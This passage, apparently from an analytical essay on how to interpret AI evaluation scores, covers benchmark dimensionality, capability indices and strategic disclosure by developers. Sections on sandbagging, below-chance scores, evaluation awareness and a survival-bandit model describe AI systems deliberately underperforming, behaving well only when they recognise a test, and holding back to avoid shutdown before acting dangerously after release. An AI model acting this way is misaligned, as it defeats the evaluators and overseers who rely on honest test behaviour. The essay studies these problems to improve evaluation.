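Suppose item k is at the edge of the set, meaning that some direction v has aₖ · v = 0 and aᵢ · v ≤ 0 for all the other items. Item k contributes nothing to the balance in that direction, so the other items must balance by themselves both before and after we add it. Now suppose that adding item k raised some estimates and lowered none. If all the weights are positive, every sum aᵢ · θ would go up, and every slope ℓᵢ′ would go down by concavity. Because the values of aᵢ · v for the other items are zero or negative, with at least one negative, these lower slopes would push the total above zero, which contradicts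 the balance. The same argument rules out lowering some estimates and raising none, so if the estimates change at all, at least one rises and at least one falls.

A test has at least as many of these edge items as the number of abilities it measures. The proof holds for any answer to item k, so no answer to an edge item can improve every estimate. Jordan and Spiess left open whether a test of three or more abilities could avoid the paradox for one of them.

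### What a correlated prior does

Maximum likelihood ignores the prior, which matters because abilities are often correlated. If systems that search well also tend to know biology, a good search score is direct evidence of biology knowledge, and that evidence can outweigh the explaining-away effect.

Suppose one test score is the sum of biology ability, search ability and an error, and a second is the sum of search ability and an error. Both abilities have a spread of 10, and the abilities and errors are all normally distributed. The table shows how much each extra point on the second score changes the estimate of biology ability.

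| Correlation between abilities | Error spread of 10 | Error spread of 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.20 | −0.55 |
| 0.4 | −0.08 | −0.40 |
| 0.8 | +0.07 | −0.10 |
| 0.9 | +0.12 | +0.02 |

The reversal disappears at a correlation of about 0.62 when the tests are noisier and 0.88 when they are more precise. Making both tests longer can bring the reversal back, because more precise data reduce the influence of the prior.

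In 2010 Hooker proved that, with three or more abilities, Bayesian estimates can be paradoxical even if all the abilities are positively correlated and each item measures only one. This is possible because positive correlation guarantees affiliation for two normal variables but not for three.

### How often it happened in a real test

Finkelman, Hooker and Wang (2010), in *Prevalence and Magnitude of Paradoxical Results in Multidimensional Item Response Theory*, looked for the effect in an English test for fifth-grade students learning the language. The test had one dimension for reading and writing and another for listening. Using 67 items, they fitted the model to 5,000 students and examined another 2,500. For each student, a program changed correct answers to incorrect ones, one at a time, as long as this raised the estimate on a given dimension.

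With a prior correlation of zero, most students could gain a non-negligible amount by getting more answers wrong. Jordan and Spiess estimate that between 4% and 20% of the students who failed listening, depending on the pass mark, could have passed this way. These figures leave out students who passed and allow any number of changed answers, so they overstate how often one correct answer decides a result. Prior correlations of 0.4 and 0.8 removed most of the problem, though a few students would still have passed this way.

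This was one test, and in 2018 Jordan and Spiess knew of no other systematic study of how large the effect is in real data. The figures don't show how often the effect would occur with AI benchmarks.

### Whether anything has gone wrong

Several psychometricians replied that the estimates are correct. *A Note on Explaining Away and Paradoxical Results* (van Rijn and Rijmen, 2012) identified the paradox as a case of explaining away. *On Compensation in Multidimensional Response Modeling* (van der Linden, 2011) showed that estimates trade off against each other in the same way in a much wider class of statistical models, and argued that this only seems unfair. *A Paradox by Another Name Is Good Estimation* (Reckase and Luo) found that an extra answer improves the estimate of the abilities taken together, even when the estimate of one ability moves the "wrong" way.

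On this view, Jane can't object to the inference, only to a rule under which she can lose a place by answering correctly. Hooker and colleagues thought that objection was sufficient, because students shouldn't have to wonder whether their best answer will hurt them. Schollmeyer and colleagues also question the inference itself, because it depends on the model's list of abilities being right. If every item measured a separate ability, Jane would be at least as able as Jill in every respect.

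For an AI evaluation, the reply seems right about the inference. Nobody is owed a place, and an evaluator who refused to lower an estimate after a success would sometimes knowingly report a wrong one. But the doubt about the list of abilities remains, and the results are easy to misread. In the opening example, passing task 2 halves the estimate of the system's biology knowledge, but the system has passed task 1 and can still do whatever that task requires. A reader could easily take the lower estimate for good news about safety, when it matters only for what the system could do without a search tool. An evaluator should therefore report the probability that the system can do the dangerous task, under stated conditions, alongside any estimates of the separate abilities.

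### How far benchmarks measure one thing

If a single ability accounted for nearly all the differences between AI systems, explaining away would hardly matter. Psychologists know that people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, and they call the common factor behind this *g*. Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, points out that general intelligence in this sense is about how abilities correlate, not how many there are. A system's competence at many things therefore doesn't show that a common factor exists.

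To look for a general factor in AI, researchers treat models as the test-takers and benchmarks as the tests. In early work from 2023, Ilić found one general factor among language models, while Burnell and colleagues found three factors, for reasoning, comprehension and language modelling. The number of factors found depends on which models and benchmarks an analyst includes.

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, compared how pairs of benchmarks rank the models tested on both. It reported a median rank correlation of 0.79 for pairs in the same category and 0.68 for pairs in different categories. If categories such as mathematics and coding measured quite separate abilities, the second figure should be much lower than the first.

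Part of this agreement comes from progress over time. Epoch AI's *Benchmark scores are well correlated* warns that models released years apart differ on almost any task, which raises the correlations. The effect can be large. Suppose two abilities have a correlation of 0.7 across all models, and that current frontier models vary only a quarter as much on the first ability as the full set does. If the relationship is otherwise the same, the correlation among frontier models is

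0.7 × 0.25 / √(0.7² × 0.25² + 1 − 0.7²) ≈ 0.24

So a benchmark that predicts very well whether a 2026 model will beat a 2023 model at some other task can still be a poor guide to which of two 2026 models is better at that task.

### A single scale and what it leaves over

The high correlations led Epoch to build the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which put nearly 40 benchmarks on one scale when it was launched. Each model has a capability C, and Epoch AI fits a logistic curve to the scores on each benchmark. In the usual notation this is

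expected score = 1 / (1 + exp[−a(C − D)])

where D is the difficulty of the benchmark and a is how steeply scores rise with capability. The scale has no natural units, so two models fix it, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. A forum post, *General capability*, objects that the intervals depend on modelling assumptions, as they do for IQ, so ten points needn't mean the same improvement everywhere on the scale. This doesn't affect the order of the estimates, but it does matter to anyone who extrapolates the index or averages it.

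The index assumes that capability has a single dimension, so it can't test whether that is true. This assumption corresponds to the first condition of the total-score theorem. Every curve rises with C, so a better score on any one benchmark raises the expected score on all the others. To check the assumption, an analyst has to look at what the single scale fails to predict.

Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* does this with principal component analysis. This method finds the weighted sum of scores that explains the most variation between models, then the next best sum that is uncorrelated with the first, and so on. To see which components were real, Epoch compared their sizes with those from random data of the same shape. One component was large, a second was of borderline significance, and the rest were consistent with noise. The second was high for models that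 were good at agentic tasks but poor at vision and apparently also at mathematics. Epoch called it "Claudiness" after Anthropic's Claude models.

A borderline result could be a fluke, but if the second component is real, then of two models with the same overall capability, the one with the better agentic scores will tend to be worse at mathematics. The index does not show this trade-off. *A Four Axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* extends the single scale to four axes with a multidimensional item response model, partly because some benchmarks are trivial for people and hard for AI. Four axes may well describe the data better, but they also mean that a better score can lower an ability estimate, unless each benchmark depends on only one axis.

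### Humanity's Last Exam

A single benchmark may also test several abilities. Humanity's Last Exam (HLE) has 2,500 expert-level questions in eight subject areas, and people often read its subject scores as measures of distinct capabilities. Sharma, Nadela and Matteson (2026) tested this interpretation in *Dimensionality and Measurement Precision in HLE's Multiple-Choice Subset*. They analysed 29 models' answers to 428 text-only questions, leaving out 85 that none of the models answered correctly.

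With so few models, chance alone will produce some apparent grouping by subject, even in a test of one ability. Sharma and colleagues therefore simulated thousands of datasets, some with one ability and others with two or three abilities correlated to varying degrees. The table compares the real results with the single-ability simulations.

| Measure | Real data | Average with one ability | Evidence of separate abilities |
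|---|---|---|---|
| Variance in the main components that subject labels explain | 3.5% | 3.1% | 4.2% or more |
| Extra correlation between items in the same subject (Cohen's d) | 0.016 | 0.006 | 0.047 or more |
| Lowest correlation between ability in one subject and overall ability | 0.81 | 0.82 | well below average |
| Median rank correlation between subjects | 0.43 | 0.68 | well below average |

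The first three measures are close to what a single ability would produce. The first is the most informative, because it detected separate abilities in 79% of simulations when their correlation was 0.8, and in 97% when it was 0.7. At 0.9 it detected them only about a third of the time, so it could have missed abilities that correlated this strongly. The third measure seldom detects separate abilities, so it adds little evidence.

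But the fourth measure doesn't fit a strict single factor. Only 0.6% of the single-ability simulations had a correlation between subjects as low as 0.43, which is unlikely to be luck even allowing for the four measures tested. Sharma and colleagues conclude that one general factor dominates and that the subject scores don't justify claims about distinct capabilities, although models' rankings shift somewhat between subjects. The extra abilities may also cut across subjects. The simulations didn't include abilities of that kind, and Sharma and colleagues acknowledge that their subject-based measures would miss them.

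The study is also least informative about the strongest models. Its questions best distinguish models of middling ability, and precision drops sharply in the range that only the top two or three models reached. Those included Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, which newer models have since overtaken.

### From a common factor to one dangerous capability

A common factor makes general benchmarks relevant to a specific danger. Suppose general capability and skill at designing pathogens are jointly normal across models, and the skill becomes dangerous two standard deviations above the mean, a level that 2.3% of models reach. The table gives the probability that a model exceeds that level.

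| General capability | Correlation of 0.9 | Correlation of 0.7 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 spread above average | 0.6% | 3% |
| 2 spreads above average | 32% | 20% |
| 3 spreads above average | 95% | 56% |

The probability rises with general capability in both columns, as MLR requires. With a correlation of 0.7, though, 44% of the models at the highest level in the table would lack the dangerous skill, and a few of those at the lowest level would have it. It is therefore reasonable to use a general index to set a prior and to decide whether to test a model directly, but the index can't replace the test.

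Even the correlation is hard to know, because estimating it requires direct measurements of the dangerous skill in many models, which neither Epoch's correlations nor the HLE study provides. It also describes only models as developers have built them so far. General capability and hacking skill may rise together mainly because both improve with more computing power and data, but a developer can change one much more than the other. Training a model heavily on hacking could make it far more dangerous than its index would predict, and removing virology papers from the training data could make it less skilled at biology than its index would predict. A factor analysis of past models would not reveal either effect.

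A pass on the direct test is also weaker evidence of specific knowledge when general ability could explain it. Sharma and colleagues note that models may answer multiple-choice questions by eliminating wrong options, without knowing the subject. Suppose a weak model would pass a multiple-choice virology test 80% of the time with practical laboratory knowledge and 30% without it, while a strong reasoner would pass 95% of the time with it and 80% without. If the evaluator initially gives each model a 30% chance of having practical knowledge, a pass raises that to 53% for the weak model but only 34% for the strong one. To learn more about the strong model, the evaluator needs tasks that reasoning alone can't solve.

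## Systems and developers that respond to how the score will be used

Scores can depend on how people will use them. A system may deliberately underperform on a hacking test if a high score would delay its release, and harder tasks won't reveal its ability if it fails those on purpose too. A developer may also train a model for the benchmarks that customers read.

### Capable systems that score low on purpose

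A system sandbags when it deliberately scores lower on an evaluation than it could. Suppose a capable system sandbags with probability q on the first section's three-score test, and always scores low when it does. Incapable systems score as before.

| | Low | Middling | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incapable system | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| Capable system | 0.1 + 0.9q | 0.3(1 − q) | 0.6(1 − q) |
| Likelihood ratio | (0.1 + 0.9q) / 0.6 | 1 − q | 6(1 − q) |

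As q increases, the ratio for a low score rises and the other two fall. This produces three thresholds:

- Above q = 1/3, a low score is more alarming than a middling one, because 0.1 + 0.9q exceeds 0.6(1 − q).
- Above q = 5/9, a low score raises the estimate above the prior, because 0.1 + 0.9q exceeds 0.6.
- Above q = 7/9, a low score is more alarming than a high one, because 0.1 + 0.9q exceeds 3.6(1 − q).

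From a prior of 20%, the probability that the system is capable becomes:

| q | After low | After middling | After high |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4% | 20% | 60% |
| 10% | 7% | 18% | 57% |
| 1/3 | 14% | 14% | 50% |
| 5/9 | 20% | 10% | 40% |
| 7/9 | 25% | 5% | 25% |
| 90% | 27% | 2% | 13% |

Even if every capable system sandbagged, a low score would raise the estimate only to 29%, because most incapable systems score low too. Sandbagging does more harm by causing developers to miss capable systems, and this happens even while a high score is still stronger evidence of capability than a low one. At q = 1/3, the share of capable systems that score high falls from 60% to 40%, so a developer that takes precautions only after a high score misses 60% of capable systems instead of 40%.

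Dominance lasts longer than MLR. Up to q = 5/9, reaching a given mark is still never evidence against capability.

The thresholds also depend on how often less capable systems fail honestly. If honest capable systems score low with probability c and incapable ones with probability i, a low score raises the estimate when

q > (i − c) / (1 − c)

This happens once q exceeds about 4% on an easy test that 5% of incapable systems and 1% of honest capable ones fail. In the earlier three-level test, where moderate systems score low only 30% of the time, the three thresholds for telling strong from moderate are 1/9, 2/9 and 1/3 if only strong systems sandbag. A rate of sandbagging that hardly affects the comparison between strong and weak systems can therefore reverse the evidence when comparing strong and moderate ones.

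These reversals happen because underperformance is linked to capability. Suppose instead that every system, capable or not, has the same probability q of a lapse that produces a low score, perhaps because the harness crashes. The ratios for middling and high scores stay at 1 and 6, and the ratio for a low score is

(0.1 + 0.9q) / (0.6 + 0.4q)

This rises from 1/6 towards 1 as q increases but never exceeds 1. If half of all runs crash, the estimate is 15% after a low score, 20% after a middling one and 60% after a high one. On a test with more possible scores, lapses can make the lowest score less reassuring than the next one up, but they can't make it evidence of capability.

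Sandbagging systems wouldn't reverse the order either if their scores were distributed exactly like those of incapable systems. If r(s) is the likelihood ratio without sandbagging, the ratio with it is q + (1 − q) × r(s), which still rises with r(s). At q = 90%, a low score would leave the estimate at 19% and a high one would raise it only to 27%. The test would have almost no value, but a higher score would still justify a higher estimate. The reversals above occur because sandbagging systems always score low, while incapable ones score low only 60% of the time.

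### Scores below chance

On multiple-choice questions, a system that knows nothing can still guess, so a score far below the guessing rate suggests that it knew which answers to avoid. Suppose a test has 20 true-or-false questions. Informed systems answer 90% of them correctly and uninformed systems guess. But 5% of informed systems give the wrong answer whenever they know the right one, so they get only 10% correct. From a prior of 20%, the estimates are:

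| Correct answers out of 20 | Probability that the system is informed |
|---|---|
| 2 | 95% |
| 3 | 69% |
| 4 | 20% |
| 10 | below 0.01% |
| 15 | 34% |
| 18 | 99.7% |

A score of 2 is strong evidence of knowledge even though few informed systems behave this way, because a guessing system would get exactly 2 right only about once in 5,500 tests. But this method can't detect a system that underperforms by guessing, because such a system would score about 10 and look uninformed.

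Clinical psychologists use the same reasoning to detect patients who fake memory loss. *Below-Chance Blindness* (Cacioli, April 2026) tested whether it works on language models. The study gave three small models 500 ten-option questions each in physics, law, psychology and economics. Each model answered every question under four kinds of instructions, one of which told it to underperform deliberately, for a total of 24,000 answers.

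All 12 combinations of model and subject then scored above the guessing rate of 10%, with a lowest score of 15.6%. Two of the models, Qwen-2.5-7B and Phi-3.5-mini, largely ignored the instruction. The third, Llama-3-8B, did get worse, with its economics score falling from 49% to 30%. It chose one of two middle options, E or F, 58% of the time, wherever the correct answer was, rather than avoiding correct answers. On physics questions whose correct answer was E, its accuracy rose by 33 percentage points.

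When Cacioli instead asked for the answer least likely to be correct, Qwen's accuracy fell as low as 2.4% and Phi's as low as 3%. Each model answered only about 167 questions per subject under this instruction, but a guessing system would score 2.4% or less on that many only about once in 7,000 tests. So these two models could avoid correct answers, but they didn't do so when told to underperform. Cacioli suggests looking for unusual shifts in the position of answers instead. The options were in a fixed order. A follow-up, *Option-Order Randomisation Reveals a Distributional Position Attractor in Prompted Sandbagging* (2026), shuffles them.

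People who fake an impairment also rarely score below chance, so the absence of below-chance scores is only weak evidence that a model isn't deliberately underperforming. Larger models may also underperform differently because they follow instructions better.

### Misconduct tests

Honeypots and similar tests of propensity have the same problem, but with low scores. A low score means few violations, which could reflect good conduct or evaluation awareness, meaning that the system recognizes it is being tested.

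Suppose a well-disposed system completes a set of honeypots without a violation 95% of the time. A badly disposed system has a clean record 5% of the time if it doesn't recognise the tests, and always if it recognises them. If the prior probability that the system is badly disposed is 20%, a clean record lowers it to 1% if such systems never recognise the tests, to 12% if they recognise them half the time, and to 19% if they recognise them 90% of the time.

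A clean record can even raise the estimate of risk if well-disposed systems sometimes commit violations by mistake. If they avoided violations only 80% of the time, a clean record would raise the estimate once badly disposed systems recognised the tests more than 79% of the time.

Trends across models are also hard to interpret. Suppose an older model would commit violations in 20% of real situations and recognises 10% of tests, while a newer one would commit them in 30% and recognises 80%. If neither misbehaves in tests it recognises, the measured violation rate falls from 18% to 6%, even though the newer model commits more violations in real situations.

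Awareness of being tested can also make a system look worse than it is. Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026), in *EvalDetectBench*, point out that a model may misbehave because it can tell that its actions in a simulation have no consequences. So even if evaluators know that a model recognised a test, they can't assume that the measured rate of misbehaviour is too low.

### How well models recognise tests

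Li and colleagues measured this ability in 12 models. They collected 413 transcripts from evaluations and 333 from real use, including conversations and coding sessions. Each model read the transcripts and answered up to five questions about whether each one came from a test. A transcript's rating was the share of answers that pointed to a test.

The main measure, AUROC, is the probability that a randomly chosen test transcript gets a higher rating than a randomly chosen real one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The results ranged from 0.76 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Haiku 4.5 to 0.89 for Claude Opus 4.6. The newest model tested from each of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google did better than that company's older ones.

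These scores are well above chance, but models with such scores would still make many errors. Suppose the ratings of test and real transcripts are normally distributed with equal spread. To mistake no more than 5% of tests for real use, a badly disposed model with an AUROC of 0.89 would have to treat about 46% of real sessions as tests and behave well in them. With an AUROC of 0.76, the share would be about 74%. Current frontier models are newer than the ones in this study and may be better at telling tests from real use.

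Realism ratings depend partly on which model produced the transcript. In a separate experiment, this accounted for about 11% of the variance in ratings of real-use transcripts, and every model rated Claude's as the most realistic. More importantly, Li and colleagues measured what models can do when asked. In an ordinary test, a model might never consider whether it is being tested, or might consider it and behave no differently.

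Another approach is to count how often models mention that they may be in a test. Li and colleagues cite Anthropic's system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5, in which this rate rose from 20% to 80% during training. They also cite Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception, which found that Claude 3.7 Sonnet reasoned about being evaluated in up to a third of the runs in which it schemed.

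Whether a model mentions being tested is a poor guide to whether it detects the test, though. In *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026) found a direction in the internal activations of each of six open models that separated test prompts from real ones, with an AUROC above 0.7 at the best layer. But at least 94% of each model's answers to test prompts contained no sign that the model was aware of being tested, and the internal signal hardly predicted which answers did. When the researchers pushed the activations of four of the models towards the test side, those models mentioned testing more often, so the internal signal and the mentions are loosely connected. All six models are small, and real and test prompts differ in many ways besides their origin.

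So a fall in the rate of such mentions could mean that the model is less aware of tests or that evaluators see less of its awareness. Forkast reports that Apollo made this point about GPT-5.6 Sol. Different measures can also give conflicting results. The blogger thezvi, in *Claude Opus 4.8*, reports that Anthropic found more stated awareness in Opus 4.8 than in two other recent models, while a second measure pointed the other way.

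An outside evaluator declined to assess a frontier model's alignment because the model mentioned being tested so often, according to an Anthropic document cited by Heidari and colleagues. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), by more than 100 independent experts, finds that models now more commonly distinguish tests from real use, which could let dangerous capabilities go undetected. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) calls for research on tests that models can't tell from real settings. The South China Morning Post's *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests* (2026) reports that a Singapore-based laboratory found Chinese models had gone from almost no awareness of being tested to nearly the American level within months.

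A gap between tests and real use doesn't always involve a model's awareness of being tested. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes failures during internal use that the company's earlier tests had missed, and attributes them partly to the model's persistence, which gave it more opportunities to take unwanted actions.

### Whether q is large today

Researchers produced most clear cases of sandbagging on purpose. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) describes an experiment that compared models' normal scores on MMLU with their scores when prompted to aim for a particular accuracy. Models that were better at following instructions underperformed more readily. In *A Causal Model for Locating and Unlocking Sandbagging in Model Organisms*, Tan, Le and Williams-King (2026) used prompts and several kinds of training to make three small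 models sandbag, so they could study how to restore the hidden ability.

Such experiments show that a person can make q high, which matters if a developer has reason to want a low score. But they don't show how often a model would underperform without being told or trained to. There is some evidence that this happens. Cacioli cites work from 2024 in which some frontier models schemed without such an instruction, and sometimes strategically underperformed as part of the scheming.

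There are several reasons to think q is small for current models. They often score very high on tests of dangerous abilities, such as Astra's 100% on ExploitBench. If q were above 7/9 on the basic test, fewer than one capable system in seven would score high. Training also mostly rewards models for completing tasks, and recognising a test doesn't by itself give a model a reason to fail it. Anthropic judges in its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 that the model has no new concerning alignment properties.

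*Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) finds mixed evidence for some of the properties that matter to loss of control. It also reports critics' warning that research on scheming may repeat the mistakes of the 1970s ape-language studies by reading human-like strategy into behaviour without adequate controls. The *International AI Safety Report* likewise cautions that behaviour in experiments may not carry over to real use.

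On this evidence, q is probably well below a third on ordinary benchmarks. That is less certain for tests that decide whether a model is released, because a system with its own goals has the most reason to fail those. High scores from some models also can't rule out sandbagging by others. When a test has to separate neighbouring levels, a q of 1/9 may be enough to put two scores in the wrong order.

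### When failing is the way to pass

*Sandbagging in a Simple Survival Bandit Problem* (Dyer, Jarne Ornia and colleagues, 2025) models how a rational system would behave if its release depended on a low score. A misaligned system takes a series of tests, and more dangerous responses earn more points. If its total reaches a threshold, the developer shuts it down or retrains it. Otherwise the developer releases it, and it can then act as dangerously as it likes. Dyer and colleagues prove that under certain conditions, a system near the threshold will choose the response most likely to keep its total below the threshold, even if it would like to do something more dangerous. The longer the period after release, the more the system will hold back during testing.

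One simulation has 50 tests and a threshold of 1,000 points. The most dangerous response earns 78 points on average, so a system that always gave it would total about 3,900. The optimal system gives it for the first five to ten tests, then switches to safer responses to stay under 1,000. An honest, much weaker system that averaged 15 points would total 750, and an evaluator who saw only the totals could hardly tell the two apart. This result requires a system that understands the rule, has a stable goal and values its release. It is unclear whether any current system meets all three conditions.

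Economists have studied a related problem in which the person taking the test wants to pass. *Optimal adaptive testing* (Deb and Stewart, 2018) models a tester who assigns tasks one at a time and then decides whether to pass the candidate. The candidate knows his own ability and chooses how hard to try. He succeeds at a task with probability a × θ, where θ is his ability on that task and a is his effort, between 0 and 1. Effort is no burden to him, but he may still fail on purpose if that leads to easier tasks. For example, a job applicant might pretend not to know a topic to avoid more damaging questions about it.

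Deb and Stewart define a condition called group monotonicity, which holds when no candidate the tester wants to reject is better at any task than a candidate she wants to pass. If this condition holds and one task is more informative than all the others, the tester should always assign that task. Candidates then do best by trying their hardest, and the tester should pass those who succeed more than a fixed number of times. For any task that violates the condition, they show that in some settings always assigning the most informative task is a mistake, because candidates no longer have the right incentives to try.

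A test of dangerous capability violates group monotonicity on every task, because the systems to reject are the more capable ones. In this model, a tester who wants to release only weak systems does no better by using such a test than by ignoring its results. Suppose a weak system would succeed on a task with probability 0.3 and a strong one with probability 0.6. The strong system can lower its chance to 0.3 by trying half as hard. It can match the weak system in this way on every task, so it can pass at least as often as the weak one, whatever rule the tester uses.

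Testers of AI systems have options that Deb and Stewart's tester lacks. A system may not know or care what a high score will lead to. Developers can also train it to try, which an employer can't do with a job applicant before an interview. Better elicitation helps here only if it changes how hard the system tries, not just which tools it has.

### Results that developers withhold

Developers also decide which results to publish. Milgrom modelled this kind of choice as a "persuasion game" in which a salesman has several pieces of data about a product and can report or conceal any of them, but can't lie. The buyer can tell when the salesman is concealing something. Milgrom proved that in equilibrium, the salesman reveals everything relevant, because the buyer would assume the worst about anything withheld.

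For example, suppose a developer has a test score from 1 to 10, each equally likely, and wants readers to think well of its model. If readers took silence to mean an average score of 5.5, developers with scores of 6 or more would publish. Readers would then take silence to mean an average of 3, so developers with a 4 or 5 would publish too. This continues until readers take silence to mean a 1, and only a developer with that score has nothing to gain by publishing.

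Milgrom's proof is more general. A salesman who can always disclose everything will never choose a report that leaves the buyer with a lower estimate than full disclosure would. The buyer understands this strategy, so her estimates must be right on average. If some reports led to higher estimates than full disclosure and none led to lower ones, her average estimate would be too high. So every report must lead to the same estimate as full disclosure.

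Readers often don't know whether a result exists. Milgrom suggested modelling this uncertainty but didn't do so. In the example, suppose there is a 50% chance that the developer ran the test, and nobody else can find out whether it did. Developers with scores of 1 to 4 then withhold them, and readers who understand this will estimate a silent developer's score at 4.6. If the chance is 90%, only developers with scores of 1 or 2 withhold them, and the estimate falls to 2.9. A public commitment to run a test therefore makes silence more informative, even if the developer doesn't promise to publish the result.

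Readers also need to know which result the developer would prefer. A developer that wants to appear safe has a reason to withhold a high score on a hacking test, so a missing score should raise the estimate of danger. A developer that wants to sell security tools has a reason to withhold a low score. If both motives are plausible, readers can't be sure whether a missing score should raise or lower their estimate.

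Developers of both weak and strong models may also leave scores unpublished. A developer with a moderately good model may publish its score on an easy benchmark to prove that the model isn't weak, while one whose model is already famous may not bother, which economists call countersignalling. A missing score then makes it more likely that the model is either weak or strong, and only other evidence can show which.

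### The best of several runs

Sometimes readers can take in only some of a developer's results. Milgrom considers a salesman who has N observations about a product and a buyer who can absorb only k of them. The observations are conditionally independent given the product's quality and satisfy the strict monotone likelihood ratio property, so a better observation is stronger evidence of high quality. There is an equilibrium in which the salesman reports the k best observations and the buyer assumes that the rest are no better than the worst one reported. The same reasoning applies to a developer that runs a test N times and publishes the best score.

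If everyone knows N and it is the same for all systems, the best score still has an MLR. Let F(s | θ) be the probability that a single run scores s or less, and f(s | θ) its density. The density of the best of N independent runs is

N × F(s | θ)^(N − 1) × f(s | θ)

so the likelihood ratio for levels H > L is

[F(s | H) / F(s | L)]^(N − 1) × f(s | H) / f(s | L)

If a single run has an MLR, neither factor falls as s rises, so their product doesn't fall either. Using the best score from several runs can still change the size of the update a great deal. On the basic test without sandbagging, a middling score from a single run leaves a 20% prior unchanged. If the best of five runs is middling, the estimate falls to 0.5%, because a capable system would almost certainly have scored high at least once.

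If the number of runs, N, depends on capability, incapable systems can be more likely than capable ones to have a high published score. Suppose developers of capable systems run the test once, while developers of incapable systems run it 20 times and publish only the best score. An incapable system then has an 88% chance of a high published score, compared with 60% for a capable one.

| Published score | Five runs for every system | 20 runs if incapable, one if capable |
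|---|---|---|
| Low | 0.003% | 99.9% |
| Middling | 0.5% | 38% |
| High | 38% | 15% |

The order in the last column is completely reversed. Real developers are unlikely to differ this much, but those disappointed by their first results have more reason to try again. Even if N is unrelated to capability, a higher score can be weaker evidence of higher capability when readers don't know N. In the earlier model of scores that fall short of capability, all scores below the weaker of two levels are equally good evidence about which level is right. If some developers publish one run and others the best of 100, a score just below the weaker level supports the stronger level less than a much lower score does.

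In tests of dangerous capabilities, the best score from a known number of runs can be more useful than the average, because a system that fails or holds back in some runs may still show its ability in another.

### Training aimed at known tests

A developer can also raise a score before the test by choosing what to train. This can produce real ability, unlike cheating during a test, but only of the kind the test rewards. Suppose a developer has 16 units of effort to divide between two skills, and that e units raise a skill from 40 to 40 + 10√e. If the benchmark tests only the first skill, the developer puts everything into it. The model scores 80 on the benchmark, but its average over both skills is 60. If the developer doesn't know which skill the benchmark will test, it does best by splitting its effort equally, and the model scores about 68 on either skill. If both skills matter equally,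 this second model is more capable than the first, even though its benchmark score is lower.

Readers therefore have to consider how much a developer stood to gain from a high score. Suppose a score equals θ + k × g, where g is the developer's talent for raising scores without raising θ, and k depends on the rewards for doing so. Let θ and g be independent and normally distributed, with standard deviations of 10 and 5. Each extra point on the score raises the estimate of θ by 0.8 when k is 1, but by only 0.2 when k is 4, because most of the variation in scores then comes from g. The economists Alex Frankel and Navin Kartik call this effect muddled information.

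A higher score still raises the estimate of θ as long as θ and g are independent. But developers with weaker models may put more work into raising their scores, which would make θ and g negatively correlated. If the correlation is −0.6 and k is 4, each extra point lowers the estimate of θ by about 0.08.

Haupt, Hartenstein and colleagues (2026), in *Welfare, Improvability, and Variance*, model how a benchmark's scoring rule affects what developers work on. The benchmark gives each item a weight, and a developer puts more effort into whatever raises the weighted total most cheaply. For a single item with social value w, the best weight is

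v = x × w / (x + r × s)

where x measures how easily effort improves the item, s is the noise in its score and r is the developer's dislike of risk. If r × s equals x, the item should get half the weight its social value alone would suggest. The usual practice of weighting all items equally ignores these differences.

Haupt and colleagues examined items from several standard benchmarks using small models that had received different amounts of training. The cheapest way to improve about half the items was supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model on example answers. For a third it was reinforcement learning, which rewards good answers, and for only 14% it was more of the initial training on large amounts of text. They conclude that weighting all items equally would steer developers towards the items that fine-tuning improves. The figures may differ for frontier models, but the argument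 would apply to any developer that wants a high total.

One remedy is to keep developers uncertain about what the test will contain. *Strategic Evaluation*, by Truong, Wang and colleagues, models an evaluator that announces how it will choose tasks, a developer that then decides what to train, and a score that the evaluator publishes afterward. Neither side knows every task that matters to society. The paper shows that for any announced, fixed set of tasks that leaves out some that matter, there are cases in which the developer neglects the omitted ones. If the evaluator instead picks a task at random from a secret set, the developer does best by training for every task it thinks the set might include, in proportion to how likely each one is.

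A developer may train for tasks the evaluator has never thought of if it suspects that the evaluator might test them. This puts the developer's greater knowledge to use, but the benefit depends on what the developer believes the evaluator will test. Truong and colleagues prove that the loss to society is small if those beliefs match what society needs. But a developer that correctly guesses that the evaluator mostly tests mathematics in English will neglect everything else.

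The secret also leaks over time. If the evaluator reveals k tasks in each of t rounds, and F tasks matter in total, the upper bound on the loss grows in proportion to

k × t / (k × t + F)

Suppose 1,000 tasks matter and a model's results on individual tasks have a spread of 20 points. With 10 tasks per round, the published average has a random error of about 6 points, and after ten rounds the bound has reached 9% of its maximum. With 100 tasks per round, the error falls to 2 points, but the bound reaches 50% of its maximum after ten rounds. An evaluator therefore has to choose between precise scores and a test that stays hard to predict. Drawing fresh questions of the same kinds doesn't solve this, because the developer gradually learns which kinds to expect. Truong and colleagues find that the evaluator has to keep adding kinds of task that its test has left out.

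## From a capability estimate to a risk estimate

Even if nobody distorts a score, it is evidence about capability, while most safety decisions depend on risk. An analyst can get from one to the other with three premises:

- The score has an MLR in capability.
- Capability, treated as a signal of risk, has an MLR in risk.
- Once we know a system's capability, its score carries no further information about its risk.

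If all three conditions hold, the score has a monotone likelihood ratio in risk. Milgrom's theorem then implies that a higher score supports a higher estimate of risk, whatever the prior.

### Why the links chain

Mathematicians call the MLR inequality total positivity of order two. *Estimation of a Likelihood Ratio Ordered Family of Distributions* (2020) suggests Samuel Karlin's 1968 monograph as a starting point on the subject. The chaining result is Karlin's basic composition formula, which *Strict Total Positivity of a Gauss Hypergeometric Kernel* (2026) restates in a more general form. *Weak decreasing stochastic order* (2016) notes that the case needed here follows from the Cauchy–Binet formula for determinants.

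By the third premise, the probability of a score at risk level r is an average over capability levels:

f(s | r) = Σ f(s | θ) × p(θ | r)

Take two scores x > y and two risk levels R > r. Multiplying out and collecting terms gives

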